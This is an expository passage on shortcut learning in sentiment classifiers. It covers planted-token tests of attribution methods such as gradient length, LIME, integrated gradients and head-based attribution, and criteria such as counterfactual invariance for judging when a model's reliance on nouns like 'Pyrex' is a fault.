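Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, tested neutral texts instead of planted words. They gave five prompted models about 20,000 social-media posts from two collections, all marked as neutral by human annotators. GPT-4 Turbo labeled 63% of the posts in one collection and 72% in the other as positive or negative. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 76% and 78%. BERT-type models fine-tuned on the same collections did so for only 27% and 21%.

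Chen and colleagues give the example "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow", which GPT-3.5 labelled negative because the writer was supposedly not looking forward to the working week. To look for a pattern, they counted words from categories such as work, leisure and family in each post. In one collection, the more leisure words the posts contained, the more often Gemma 2 2B mistook them for positive, with a correlation of 0.74.

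These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Chen and colleagues grouped the posts by their share of leisure words and gave every post the error rate of its group. This averages out most of the variation between individual posts, so the correlation is a poor measure of how much one word affects one text. They also say that their results do not establish causation. Posts about leisure may contain more exclamation marks or mild enthusiasm, and some of the human labels may be wrong. Replacing "Monday" with "Thursday" and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged would directly test their explanation.

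Newer models do better on at least some neutral texts. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 correctly classified 93.6% of 2,264 sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral, with strong results for all three labels. All the annotators had agreed on these sentences, so they were easier to classify than typical social-media posts. A model could also achieve high accuracy while depending on company names, as long as the names rarely led it to the wrong label.

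Elbouanani and colleagues left out GPT and Gemini because their full audit, with 1.9 billion data points, would have been too expensive. Testing a single noun on a current commercial model is cheap. Fifty reviews, each sent in its original form and with five substitutes, require 300 requests. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5, as Nakagawa and colleagues did, reveals shifts too small to change a label. A prompted model can give different answers to the same request, so it also helps to send the unedited reviews several times. To count as an effect of the word, the difference in ratings between "Pyrex" and its substitutes should be clearly larger than the variation across these repeats.

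## Which attribution methods find words known to be shortcuts

People usually pick the word for a replacement test from a list of attribution scores, but attribution methods can give the same word completely different scores. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* gives the example of a BERT classifier and a short film review that mentions "eastwood". One method gave the name the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle.

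Nobody can say which method was right, because nobody knows how much the classifier used the name. Asking people to mark the important words doesn't solve this, since their marks show only which words look plausible. Sarpong and Commey note that even methods that score well on automatic measures often miss the words that people marked.

To test an attribution method, researchers add a word to the training texts so that it predicts the label, check that the classifier depends on it, and see whether the method ranks it first. Sarpong and Commey consider this kind of test important because human annotations alone cannot show what a model relied on.

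### The planted-shortcut protocol

Jasmijn Bastings and four colleagues at Google Research set out the protocol in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, which dates from 2021 and appeared at a conference in 2022. It has six steps:

1. Choose the type of shortcut that a method should be able to find.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert invented symbols at random positions, and set each label as the shortcut requires, whatever opinion the text expresses. Add these texts to the training data, and build a test set that contains only such texts.
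3. Train one model on the original data and another of the same type on the mixed data.
4. Check that the second model uses the shortcut.
5. Rank the tokens of each test text with every attribution method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted symbols.

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut. With a single-symbol shortcut, one invented symbol makes the label positive and another makes it negative. With a context shortcut, these symbols determine the label only if a further symbol also occurs in the text. With an ordered pair, both label symbols occur and the first one determines the label. Real reviews contain similar combinations, such as "3 out of 10", where neither number predicts the label without the other. For the shortcuts that need two symbols, the team also inserted lone symbols into some of the original texts without changing the labels.

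The texts were film reviews from SST-2 (about 20 tokens each) and IMDB (about ten times as long), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The planted examples made each dataset 20% larger. The models were BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time.

Models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts with a planted shortcut, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. Models trained on the original data got only half of these texts right, which shows that nothing else in the texts helped to predict the label. Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by an average of 0.6 points or less.

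The main measure is precision. If a shortcut consists of $k$ symbols, precision is the share of them that a method puts among its $k$ highest-scoring tokens, averaged over the texts in the test set $D$:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

A method that always ranks one symbol of a pair first and the other far down the list scores 0.5. The mean rank measures how far down the other symbol is, because it counts the tokens someone must read from the top of the list to find every planted symbol.

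### Results for BERT and the LSTM

The team tested the plain gradient as well as gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME. The gradient for one token is a vector with hundreds of components, which a method has to reduce to a single score. It can take the length of the vector, $\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}$, or the mean of the components, but in the mean, positive and negative components cancel out. The table gives the precision of several configurations for BERT on film reviews.

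| Method | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, pair | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
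| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Mean gradient | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Gradient length, which some researchers had dismissed as too simple, was clearly the best method for BERT, with a precision of at least 0.99 on the toxic comments. With gradient times input on IMDB, someone would have to read an average of 106 tokens down the ranking to find a single planted symbol. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros did no better. LIME found single symbols reliably, but its mean rank for the context shortcut on IMDB was 97, so it often found one symbol and missed the other.

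Small changes in configuration could matter a great deal. Another team had found single planted tokens in SST-2 only 12 to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to that team's use of mean gradients. LIME needed about 1,000 altered copies of each text; with only 100, its precision for single symbols in the toxic comments fell from 0.98 to 0.67. It also mostly did better when missing words were replaced with the unknown-word token rather than the mask token. Raising the number of steps in integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

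The methods ranked differently on the LSTM. Gradient times input found every single-symbol shortcut in all three datasets, while gradient length found only about half of the symbols in two-symbol shortcuts. A method that did well on one type of shortcut could also do poorly on another. The precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 for single symbols in IMDB to 0.35 for the context shortcut.

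Gradient length is a reasonable first method to try on a BERT classifier. However, a length is never negative, so it can show that "Pyrex" matters but not which label the word supports. The results come from a single training run of each model, and a second run might have changed some of the closer comparisons.

### Later tests with planted words

The newest test, in Delaunay's *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), used a different kind of model, which returns a probability for each possible answer in one pass, without writing any text. The largest model has 27 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as BERT. Delaunay planted triggers in 86 cases and compared single deletions, LIME and two versions of KernelSHAP.

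Delaunay points out that deleting one feature at a time misses redundancy. If a patient has two warning signs and either alone would justify immediate treatment, deleting one hardly changes the output because the other remains. Deleting "Pyrex" from a kitchen review could likewise have little effect if related words such as "casserole" and "oven-safe" remain.

Delaunay also found that KernelSHAP worked better on log-odds than on probabilities. On log-odds, it recovered 89 to 100% of the pairs in which either word was enough, compared with 57 to 82% on probabilities. Bastings and colleagues had found a similar difference with integrated gradients for BERT. With a mask baseline, precision for single symbols in the toxic comments was 0.69 on log-odds and 0.27 on probabilities. Both results are consistent with probabilities flattening near 0 and 1, so log-odds are the safer choice where the software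 allows them.

A test on features inside a network gave a weaker result. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, to the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into simpler parts. The test used 100 pairs of texts that differed by a small edit and measured how well SHAP identified the features the edit affected. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen affected feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one, so guessing would give 0.5. SHAP reached 0.79 when the edit inserted something but only 0.52 when it removed something. This may be because SHAP divides credit among the features present in a text, and the relevant feature is missing after a removal.

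### Head-based Token Attribution

The symbols used in 2021 were easy to learn because about one in six training texts was a planted example. In 2025, Eshuijs and colleagues set a harder task using actors' names in film reviews. The names appeared in between 0.01% and 1% of the training texts. Their method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), uses the late attention heads that carry the label signal in GPT-2 to score words.

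The method runs the classifier once and keeps the heads whose output favours either label by more than a threshold. This set of heads is $\mathcal{H}$. The score of token $i$ is then

$$\text{HTA}(i) = \sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal{H}} A^{l,h}_{T,i} \cdot \text{LD}\big(x_i^{\,l-1}\, W^{l,h}_{VO}\big)$$

Here $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention from the last position, $T$, to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The vector $x_i^{\,l-1}$ is the network's representation of the token just before that layer, and the matrix $W^{l,h}_{VO}$ turns it into what the head would pass on. LD is the label difference from the circuit analysis, and values above zero favour the negative label.

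Suppose one head gives "Freeman" an attention of 0.6 and the information from that name has an LD of −2, while "dozed" has an attention of 0.1 and an LD of +3. The scores are −1.2 and +0.3, so the head as a whole pushes towards a positive label. Unlike a plain attention weight, the score of "Freeman" would be zero if its LD were zero.

#### The comparison with LIME and integrated gradients

To compare the methods, Eshuijs and colleagues took 1,000 positive reviews and scored the name in each twice, once with the planted "bad" actor and once with a random name. A useful method should give the planted name a clearly higher score. They ignored the signs of the scores, and for names with several tokens they tried both the sum and the maximum of the token scores.

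They measured the separation with AUROC and with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the mean scores of planted and random names divided by their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{planted}} - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{planted}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{random}}^2)/2}}$$

AUROC cannot exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes a good separation from an excellent one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a $d$ of 3 gives an AUROC of 0.98 and a $d$ of 6 gives almost exactly 1. The larger gap helps in practice because someone who doesn't know which names are shortcuts has to guess the cutoff score.

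HTA and LIME had about the same AUROC, and both did better than integrated gradients whether the planted names were rare or common. HTA had a higher Cohen's $d$ than LIME. HTA also takes much less computation, since it needs one run of the classifier and no gradients. LIME needs a run for every altered copy of the text, and *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* gives the number of copies as 3,000 in one place and 1,000 in another.

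HTA had an advantage in this comparison because its designers built it around the heads that process these names. They say more research is needed to find out whether it works for other kinds of shortcut. Like circuit tracing, it requires access to the model's internal activity.

#### Label information on a later token

A high HTA score can also mislead. GPT-2's representation of a token can include information from all the words before it. If the model bases its prediction on the whole sentence, it may store the result at the full stop, which HTA would then rank first. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that this could make the last token look decisive when it has only collected information from the rest of the sentence.

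The same problem can affect nouns. One negative review blames the director for a "terrible flick". LIME gave its top score to "terrible", but HTA gave its top score to "director", which comes later. GPT-2 may associate the word "director" with negative reviews, or it may have stored the complaint at that word's position. Replacing "director" with "producer" would help to distinguish these explanations, because "producer" should also score high if the complaint is stored there.

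HTA also tends to favour later tokens within a word or rating. In "4/10", it scored "10" higher than "4", because the rating is clear only after both numbers. A brand name split into several tokens is therefore likely to get its highest score near the end.

### Preferences for word classes and positions

Some attribution methods favour certain kinds of words or positions regardless of what the model uses. Researchers can detect these preferences by comparing several methods on one trained model, because any difference between the scores must come from the methods. They can also apply one method to several models to see how much the model contributes.

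In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) applied six methods to one DistilBERT model trained on language inference. Punctuation marks made up about 10% of the tokens ranked in the top four by integrated gradients and gradient times input, but not of those ranked there by the plain gradient, LIME or a version of SHAP. Nearly every example consisted of two sentences that each ended in a full stop, so the punctuation could hardly have helped the model.

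The methods also differed in which word of a phrase they ranked higher. The researchers looked at 1,963 determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships", that both the plain gradient and gradient times input had highlighted. The plain gradient ranked the noun higher in 1,951 of them, but gradient times input ranked the determiner higher in 899 of those 1,951. So even when both methods highlighted the same phrase, one could put "Pyrex" near the top of a list and the other could put "the" there.

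Counting phrases instead of tokens raised the average agreement between methods from 0.61 to 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 means no overlap. Random selections of about the same size would score 0.54 and 0.57. Integrated gradients and gradient times input often agreed no more with the other methods than with a shuffled copy of their own scores. Versions of these two methods also did badly on BERT in the planted-symbol test, which is stronger evidence against them than disagreement.

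#### What the model contributes

*Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) compared a linear classifier, a classifier built from decision trees, an LSTM and BERT on restaurant reviews, film reviews and fake hotel reviews. It measured word importance with LIME, SHAP and each model's built-in scores, such as weights or attention. Adjectives were more important for sentiment than for spotting fakes, and in every case determiners were rarer among the important words than in the texts. Compared with the built-in scores, LIME and SHAP generally picked words whose mix of word classes was closer to that of the texts. A method that does this will pick more neutral nouns where nouns are common.

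In one restaurant review, the ten words with the largest weights in the linear classifier included "sauce", "seating" and "park". LIME's top ten for the same classifier included none of these but did include "dinner" and "the". A linear classifier makes its predictions from its weights, so LIME's list was less accurate. But LIME was at an unusual disadvantage because the classifier gave only a label. The researchers passed LIME a probability of 0.999 or 0.001 in every case, so it could not detect any change too small to reverse the label.

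Training can change which kinds of words score high even when the attribution method stays the same. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) added a term to BERT's training loss that steered its attention towards words picked out by a keyword-finding algorithm. The model's performance on film reviews stayed the same, but more adjectives and adverbs appeared among the highest-scoring words. A list with many neutral nouns may therefore reflect how the model was trained, even if its accuracy is normal.

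Associations from pretraining may matter too. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) had BERT classify gender in sentences that differed only in gendered words such as "she" and "he". Only those words could be informative, so a good explanation should credit only them. The researchers trained different layers of BERT to equivalent accuracy, and explanations were more often correct when the training included the embedding layers. When those layers were left unchanged, the scores may have been more likely to reflect what BERT had learned about other words before fine-tuning.

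A count of word classes is weaker evidence of a preference. Dong, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainability in NLP*, found that nouns, adjectives and verbs made up much of the top 30% of words by SHAP score, for three BERT-type models and three datasets. But nouns are also among the most common words in any text, so a fairer test would compare their share of the top words with their share of all words in the texts.

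#### Models with nothing to find

*Explanation Bias is a Product*, from December 2025, further isolates the effect of the method by using meaningless strings with random labels, in which no token deserved a high score. Kamp, Bakker and Blok recorded the position of the top-scoring token in each string and compared the distributions of these positions between methods. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For strings of full stops and commas in ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT, the plain gradient's average distance from the other methods was 0.51, while the average for each of the others was between 0.26 and 0.31.

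The plain gradient selected the most unusual set of positions in five of the six model and dataset combinations, yet gradient length was the best at finding planted symbols in BERT. A strong shortcut may outweigh the method's bias toward certain positions. With a weak shortcut, that bias could determine which word ranks first, so a high score for a noun at the start of a text is more suspect under this method.

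Two common faithfulness checks failed to reveal the problem. They measure how the prediction changes after removing the top word or keeping only that word. Both gave results close to zero for every method because these models did not rely on any particular token.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok also trained both models to recognise texts about cause and effect, which they did almost perfectly. LIME mostly picked causal verbs such as "increases" for BERT. Integrated gradients picked some causal verbs for ModernBERT, but also punctuation and topic words such as "climate" and "emissions", the equivalent of "Pyrex" in a kitchen review. Both the model and the method differ in this comparison, so either could explain the topic words. Applying both methods to the same model and replacing "emissions" in the texts would separate their effects.

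### Choosing a method for one's own classifier

The best method depends on the model, the shortcut and the settings, so a published ranking is only a starting point. Anyone who can retrain the classifier can run a planted-word test on their own data:

1. Invent a brand name that doesn't occur in the reviews and splits into about as many tokens as the noun in question. Invent a similar name as a control.

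2. Insert the planted name into training reviews that already have the chosen label, so that no label becomes wrong. Insert the control name equally often into positive and negative reviews. Start with a perfect association, then weaken it towards that of the real noun, which for "Pyrex" in the pooled dataset means 70% positive reviews.

3. Train the classifier with the usual settings and swap the two names in test reviews. If the output doesn't move, the classifier hasn't learned the shortcut, and a method that gives the name a low score is correct.

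4. Score the test reviews with several methods, using the same baseline, output and number of altered copies as in the real application. For BERT, good candidates are gradient length, LIME with at least 1,000 copies, and integrated gradients with a mask baseline and log-odds. Record how often each method ranks the planted name first and how well it separates that name from the control. With 200 reviews, a precision of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.02.

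5. Repeat the test with two words that predict the label only together, and with a few different random seeds.

6. Apply the methods that recovered the planted words to the original classifier, and confirm their top nouns by replacement.

Only methods that delete or replace words work on a commercial model that returns nothing but outputs. These methods need many requests per text, but the time they take depends on the model. Delaunay's decision models processed 512 altered copies of a text in 1.3 to 3.2 seconds.

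Planted words are simpler test cases than natural domain nouns. An invented symbol has no meaning from pretraining and no related words that share its association with the label, and in the 2021 protocol it predicted the label perfectly. "Pyrex" has a meaning, appears alongside related words such as "casserole" and "oven-safe", and predicts the wrong label in 30% of the reviews that contain it. A method that misses the planted word is therefore a poor choice for finding "Pyrex", but a method that always finds the planted word may still miss "Pyrex". The test also measures only whether the word ranks high, not whether a score twice as large means twice the influence.

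## Deciding whether the dependence is a fault

A replacement test can show that a classifier depends on "Pyrex", but not whether it should. Researchers usually call an unwanted association "spurious". In statistics, the word describes two things that vary together although neither causes the other, but few papers on machine learning use it that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted 287 papers by their reasons for objecting to an association, and only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that the association would not hold in new data. Irrelevance to the task came up in 104 papers, harm to people in 80, and the fact that a person would not use the feature in 53. (Some papers gave several reasons.)

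These objections can lead to different conclusions about the same association. The brightness of the night helps predict the tide because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing one would not change the other, but Bell and Wang point out that the association is stable and could still be useful. Similarly, a brand name could predict praise for years even though the name itself expresses no praise.

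Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, sort the definitions used in language processing into three kinds:

| Name | What makes an association spurious | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ingenuine | There is no apparent reason for it | People disagree about what counts as a reason |
| Ungeneralizable | It does not hold in new contexts | Someone has to choose the contexts and how large a failure matters |
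| Every-word | It links a single word to a label | "Amazing" is as spurious as "Pyrex" |

Some papers combine the criteria. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) describes spurious correlations as those that neither affect the label causally nor hold in future data. This description leaves open how to treat a brand name that has no effect on the label but still predicts it in future data.

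### The case against every single word

The every-word definition comes from Gardner and colleagues, who argue that the meaning of a text lies in how its words combine. "Amazing" can follow "not", or appear in a sarcastic remark, and a competent speaker would not judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if no single word gives any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means

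$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{word}) = 0.5$$

for every word. Real film reviews don't meet this condition, because reviewers use "amazing" mostly to praise. For Gardner and colleagues, that is a fact about the habits of reviewers and not about how language works. A classifier that relies on it may fail on texts where negation or sarcasm is more common.

An advantage of this criterion is that nobody has to decide which words deserve their weight. But Gardner and colleagues concede that using "amazing" helps to classify reviews accurately. They regard the word as a distraction only when the goal is to test whether a machine understands language. Most people who run a sentiment classifier want accurate labels, so for them the word is useful. Ravuru and Srivastava also treat opinion words differently from other associated features. They expected their tests to find no shortcuts among these words,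 because opinion words are what the task measures.

Schwartz and Stanovsky raise a further problem, which is that the argument does not stop at single words. They give a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then misjudge "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive. By the same reasoning, the associations between pairs and labels are spurious too. But removing them would require adding the same four phrases with the opposite labels, which would leave nothing to learn.

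The every-word criterion is therefore reasonable for testing language understanding, but it is a poor guide to repairing a classifier. Someone who sees "Pyrex" and "excellent" at the top of an explanation needs a reason to treat them differently.

### Pizza and "amazing"

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives a reason to treat "pizza" and "amazing" differently in the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both words predict a positive label. But changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

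He makes the argument precise with a small grammar whose sentences have three parts: a food, a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective phrase. The verb and adjective alone determine the sentiment. The grammar first samples a food and a sentiment together, and a number $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 controls how strongly they are associated. In the simplest case, where each food always produces its own word, the probabilities are as follows.

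| Food and sentiment | Probability | With $\alpha = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza, positive | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | 0.35 |
| Pizza, negative | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | 0.15 |
| Sushi, positive | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | 0.15 |
| Sushi, negative | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | 0.35 |

Half of the sentences are about pizza, so

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{pizza}) = \frac{(1+\alpha)/4}{1/2} = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}$$

which is 0.70 when $\alpha$ is 0.4, the same share as for "Pyrex" in the pooled dataset. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a sentence, because the food plays no part in determining it. This is association without causal effect. In a town where people prefer sushi, $\alpha$ might be −0.4, and the share for "pizza" would fall to 0.30.

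#### Causal effect without association

The second part of the grammar chooses the verb and the adjective. A positive sentence uses "was" and a positive adjective with probability $\beta_+$, and otherwise "wasn't" and a negative adjective. A negative sentence uses "was" and a negative adjective with probability $\beta_-$, and otherwise "wasn't" and a positive adjective. Since half of all sentences are positive,

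$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{positive adjective}) = \frac{\beta_+}{\beta_+ + (1-\beta_-)}$$

If negation is fairly rare, with $\beta_+ = 0.9$ and $\beta_- = 0.8$, this comes to 0.82. If both values are 0.5, it is exactly 0.5, and the grammar produces four kinds of sentence equally often:

| Verb and adjective | Sentiment | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| was delicious | positive | 25% |
| was disappointing | negative | 25% |
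| wasn't disappointing | positive | 25% |
| wasn't delicious | negative | 25% |

Neither "delicious" nor "wasn't" now has any association with the label, but changing either one always reverses the sentiment. Removing every word that has no association with the label would therefore make this task impossible.

Three conditions must all hold for no word to be associated with sentiment: $\alpha = 0$, $\beta_+ = \beta_-$ and $\beta_+ = 1 - \beta_-$. A larger grammar adds more conditions, so natural text will almost never meet them all. A test for association, such as the $z$-test, will therefore pick out many harmless words in a large dataset. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful associations requires knowledge of the task. He recommends focusing on words that predict the label even though changing them would not change the label.

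The grammar assumes that the food has no effect on the sentiment. Nouns in real sentences can affect it, since "cold" is positive for "beer" but negative for "burger". Checking whether a given noun behaves like "pizza" in the grammar therefore requires real sentences.

### Counterfactual invariance

Changing a word and expecting the same answer is an informal version of a property that Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define exactly. Let $Z$ be something that should not influence the prediction, such as the brand in a kitchen review. $X(z)$ is the text that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

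$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for every pair of values $z$ and $z'$, apart from exceptions with a total probability of zero.

Invariance to the brand is a stricter requirement than an average shift of zero. If changing the brand raised the output by 0.5 in half the reviews and lowered it by 0.5 in the rest, the average shift would be zero, but the output would still depend on the brand.

The definition is about the prediction, while Eisenstein's pizza example is about the true label. If swapping the noun changes the prediction but not the true label, the classifier has a fault. A classifier can also have the opposite fault, such as ignoring "wasn't" and keeping the same prediction when the label should change.

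Nobody can observe the text that the same customer would have written about another brand. Swapping the names only approximates that text, and does so poorly when $Z$ is broad. Veitch and colleagues give the example of replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", known for romances, to test whether film genre affects a predicted star rating. A review of a romance would differ in much more than the actor's name.

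Invariance helps when a classifier is applied to new data. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best invariant predictor on the training data is also the best invariant predictor on the new data. The conditions include that the overall share of each label and the way opinions produce text stay the same. The association between $Z$ and the label may change.

Veitch and colleagues' definition leaves the choice of $Z$ to the analyst, and they say that using genre to predict sentiment may be reasonable in some applications. For example, if Sandler makes good comedies but bad films of other kinds, his name and the genre together carry information about the rating that neither carries alone.

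### Necessity and sufficiency

A swap test gives a misleading verdict on a word like "not", since replacing it should change the prediction. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, therefore measure two things separately. The probability of necessity (PN) starts from texts that contain the word and have a given label $y$. It is the probability that the label would change if another word that fits the context took its place:

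$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y_{\text{word replaced}} \neq y \mid \text{word present},\ Y = y\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) starts from texts that lack the word and have a different label. It is the probability that putting the word in would produce $y$:

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y_{\text{word inserted}} = y \mid \text{word absent},\ Y \neq y\big)$$

Both refer to the true label, not a classifier's output, and are averages over many contexts. Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as $1 - \text{PS}$. They admit that this definition is strict, because context can alter the effect of almost any word.

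| Word and label | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "Titanic", positive | About zero | About zero |
| "not", negative | High where it reverses the main opinion | Low, since a positive review can easily contain "not" |
| "amazing", positive | High if it is the only praise, low if there is plenty more | Fairly high in a short review, low in a long complaint |

Joshi and colleagues discuss "Titanic" and "not", but their example of high sufficiency is a whole sentence, "the movie is brilliant". The table extends their scheme to include the adjective "amazing". Because "amazing" also has low necessity in a review full of praise, low necessity is not enough to identify a domain noun, which must have low sufficiency too.

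How "not" differs from an adjective depends on the texts as well as the words. In Eisenstein's grammar, which has two verbs and two adjectives, "wasn't" and "delicious" both have a necessity and a sufficiency of 1. In a long review, adding one "not" or one "delicious" often doesn't change the overall sentiment.

Even a film's title can affect the sentiment of a sentence. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who describes a film as on a similar level to *Titanic*. Replacing *Titanic* with the title of a notoriously bad film would turn the comparison into an insult. A few such sentences do not justify a general preference for the word, but a classifier's response to it in these sentences should not count as an error.

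Dependence on a domain noun is easier to judge than dependence on a necessary word. To test "Titanic", the tester swaps the title and expects the output to stay the same. To test "not", the tester has to change the rest of the sentence, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues show how much these can matter, using pairs of sentences that share most of their words although one does not follow from the other. RoBERTa-large was right about 94% of such pairs from its usual benchmark but only 56% of those from a test set with more difficult grammar. The low figure therefore overstates how much the model relied on shared words alone.

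Estimating either probability for a real word requires people to relabel the edited texts, which is expensive. For most domain nouns, Joshi and colleagues would accept a judgement based on knowledge of the task.

### Nouns and adjectives that matter in one domain

Human judgement works reasonably well for isolated words. Wang and Culotta had two annotators decide whether each strongly weighted word would be a determining factor in labelling a sentence, all else being equal. The annotators agreed on 96% of the words. In the film reviews, 90 words were spurious and 174 genuine, but in the Kindle book reviews spurious words outnumbered genuine ones by 119 to 100.

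Wang and Culotta count "typo" as genuine in the Kindle reviews, though it would be a neutral noun in a grammar handbook. "I found a typo in every chapter" is a complaint, and it stops being one if "footnote" replaces "typo". The noun names a defect in the product, so a reader needs no adjective to understand the criticism. "Leak" in a review of a flask and "refund" in almost any review work similarly.

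Some opinion words also matter a great deal in one dataset and hardly occur in another. Wang and colleagues mention "delicious" in restaurant reviews and "ambitious" in film reviews. The same is true of "Spielberg", so a criterion based only on whether a word is useful elsewhere would reject both "delicious" and "Spielberg". Swapping words distinguishes the two, because replacing "delicious" with "bland" changes the verdict on the meal, while replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name doesn't change the verdict on the film.

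Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge each word. The annotators saw example sentences containing the word and answered yes or no to whether it determined the sentiment in most of them. They confirmed "Pyrex", "Cuisinart" and "burgers" as shortcuts. Their agreement was good, at 0.72 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. They also confirmed "cannot" as a shortcut in restaurant reviews, although it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A single yes or no per word is too coarse for words that affect sentiment only in combination with other words.

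### Reading a review or forecasting its rating

Some neutral nouns predict what people think of a product. If a manufacturer makes good dishes, its name is useful evidence about the next rating, especially when the review is short or mixed. A shop that wants to fill in missing star ratings therefore has good reason to use the name. But if the shop also wants to know what its customers wrote, it can't rely on the brand's reputation.

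Many datasets blur this distinction because their labels come from ratings. The positive and negative labels in the IMDB dataset are based on reviewers' scores, and each Kindle sentence takes the label of its whole review. Training on these labels rewards a classifier for predicting the rating, even if its users want it to classify the opinion expressed in the text. The two goals usually lead to the same label. Wang and Culotta checked 500 Kindle sentences by hand and found that the review's label fit 484 of them. The goals differ mainly when the wording leaves the opinion unclear, which is also when a brand name can most easily change the prediction.

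Swapping a noun in a review cannot change the stars the customer already gave, but it could change the label a careful reader would assign. The effect of a swap must therefore be judged against the reader's label. For a forecast of the star rating, it is better to ask whether the noun still predicts the rating once the rest of the text is known.

Schwartz and Stanovsky defend a wider use of background knowledge. People constantly rely on default assumptions to understand texts that leave things out, and a model without them would miss a central part of language understanding. On this view, someone who reads only "It's the new Spielberg" might reasonably guess that the writer is pleased. But they suggest that models should decline to answer or ask for clarification when the context is insufficient. A sentiment classifier with a neutral label can decline simply by choosing that label.

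### Four questions

The competing criteria become easier to apply as a series of questions about a particular classifier and its use.

1. **What is the task?** Write down whether the output should represent the opinion in the text, forecast a rating or test language understanding. Only for a test of understanding is it a problem that "excellent" predicts the label.

2. **Would swapping the noun change a careful reader's label?** Read 20 or 30 sentences with the noun and try several replacements, some from the same category and some from outside it. If the label stays the same but the classifier's output moves, the dependence is a fault in a classifier meant to read opinions. If the reader's label changes too, the classifier should respond to the word in those sentences.

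3. **Will the association hold where the model is used?** Bell and Wang note that no association holds under every possible change, so the answer has to name a setting, such as another shop or next year's products. Label a sample from that setting and compare the shares. For a forecast, this question largely decides the matter. For a classifier that reads opinions, it helps to show how urgent the repair is.

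4. **Who is harmed if it fails?** An association can be stable and still do harm. Bell and Wang point out that minority groups really are frequent targets of online abuse, so their names are associated with toxic comments. A classifier that uses this association will flag harmless comments that mention them. Average accuracy can hide such errors if they fall on a small group.

The verdicts for the four example words depend on the task.

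| Word | Classifier that reads opinions | Model that forecasts ratings |
|---|---|---|
| "Pyrex" | A fault | Acceptable while the mix of products and ratings stays similar |
| "Spielberg" | A fault, except in comparisons with his work | Useful for his earlier films, risky for a new one |
| "typo" | Legitimate in book reviews | Legitimate in book reviews |
| "portions" | Legitimate with words such as "small", a fault if it counts alone | Acceptable if it still predicts ratings in new reviews |

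#### "Pyrex"

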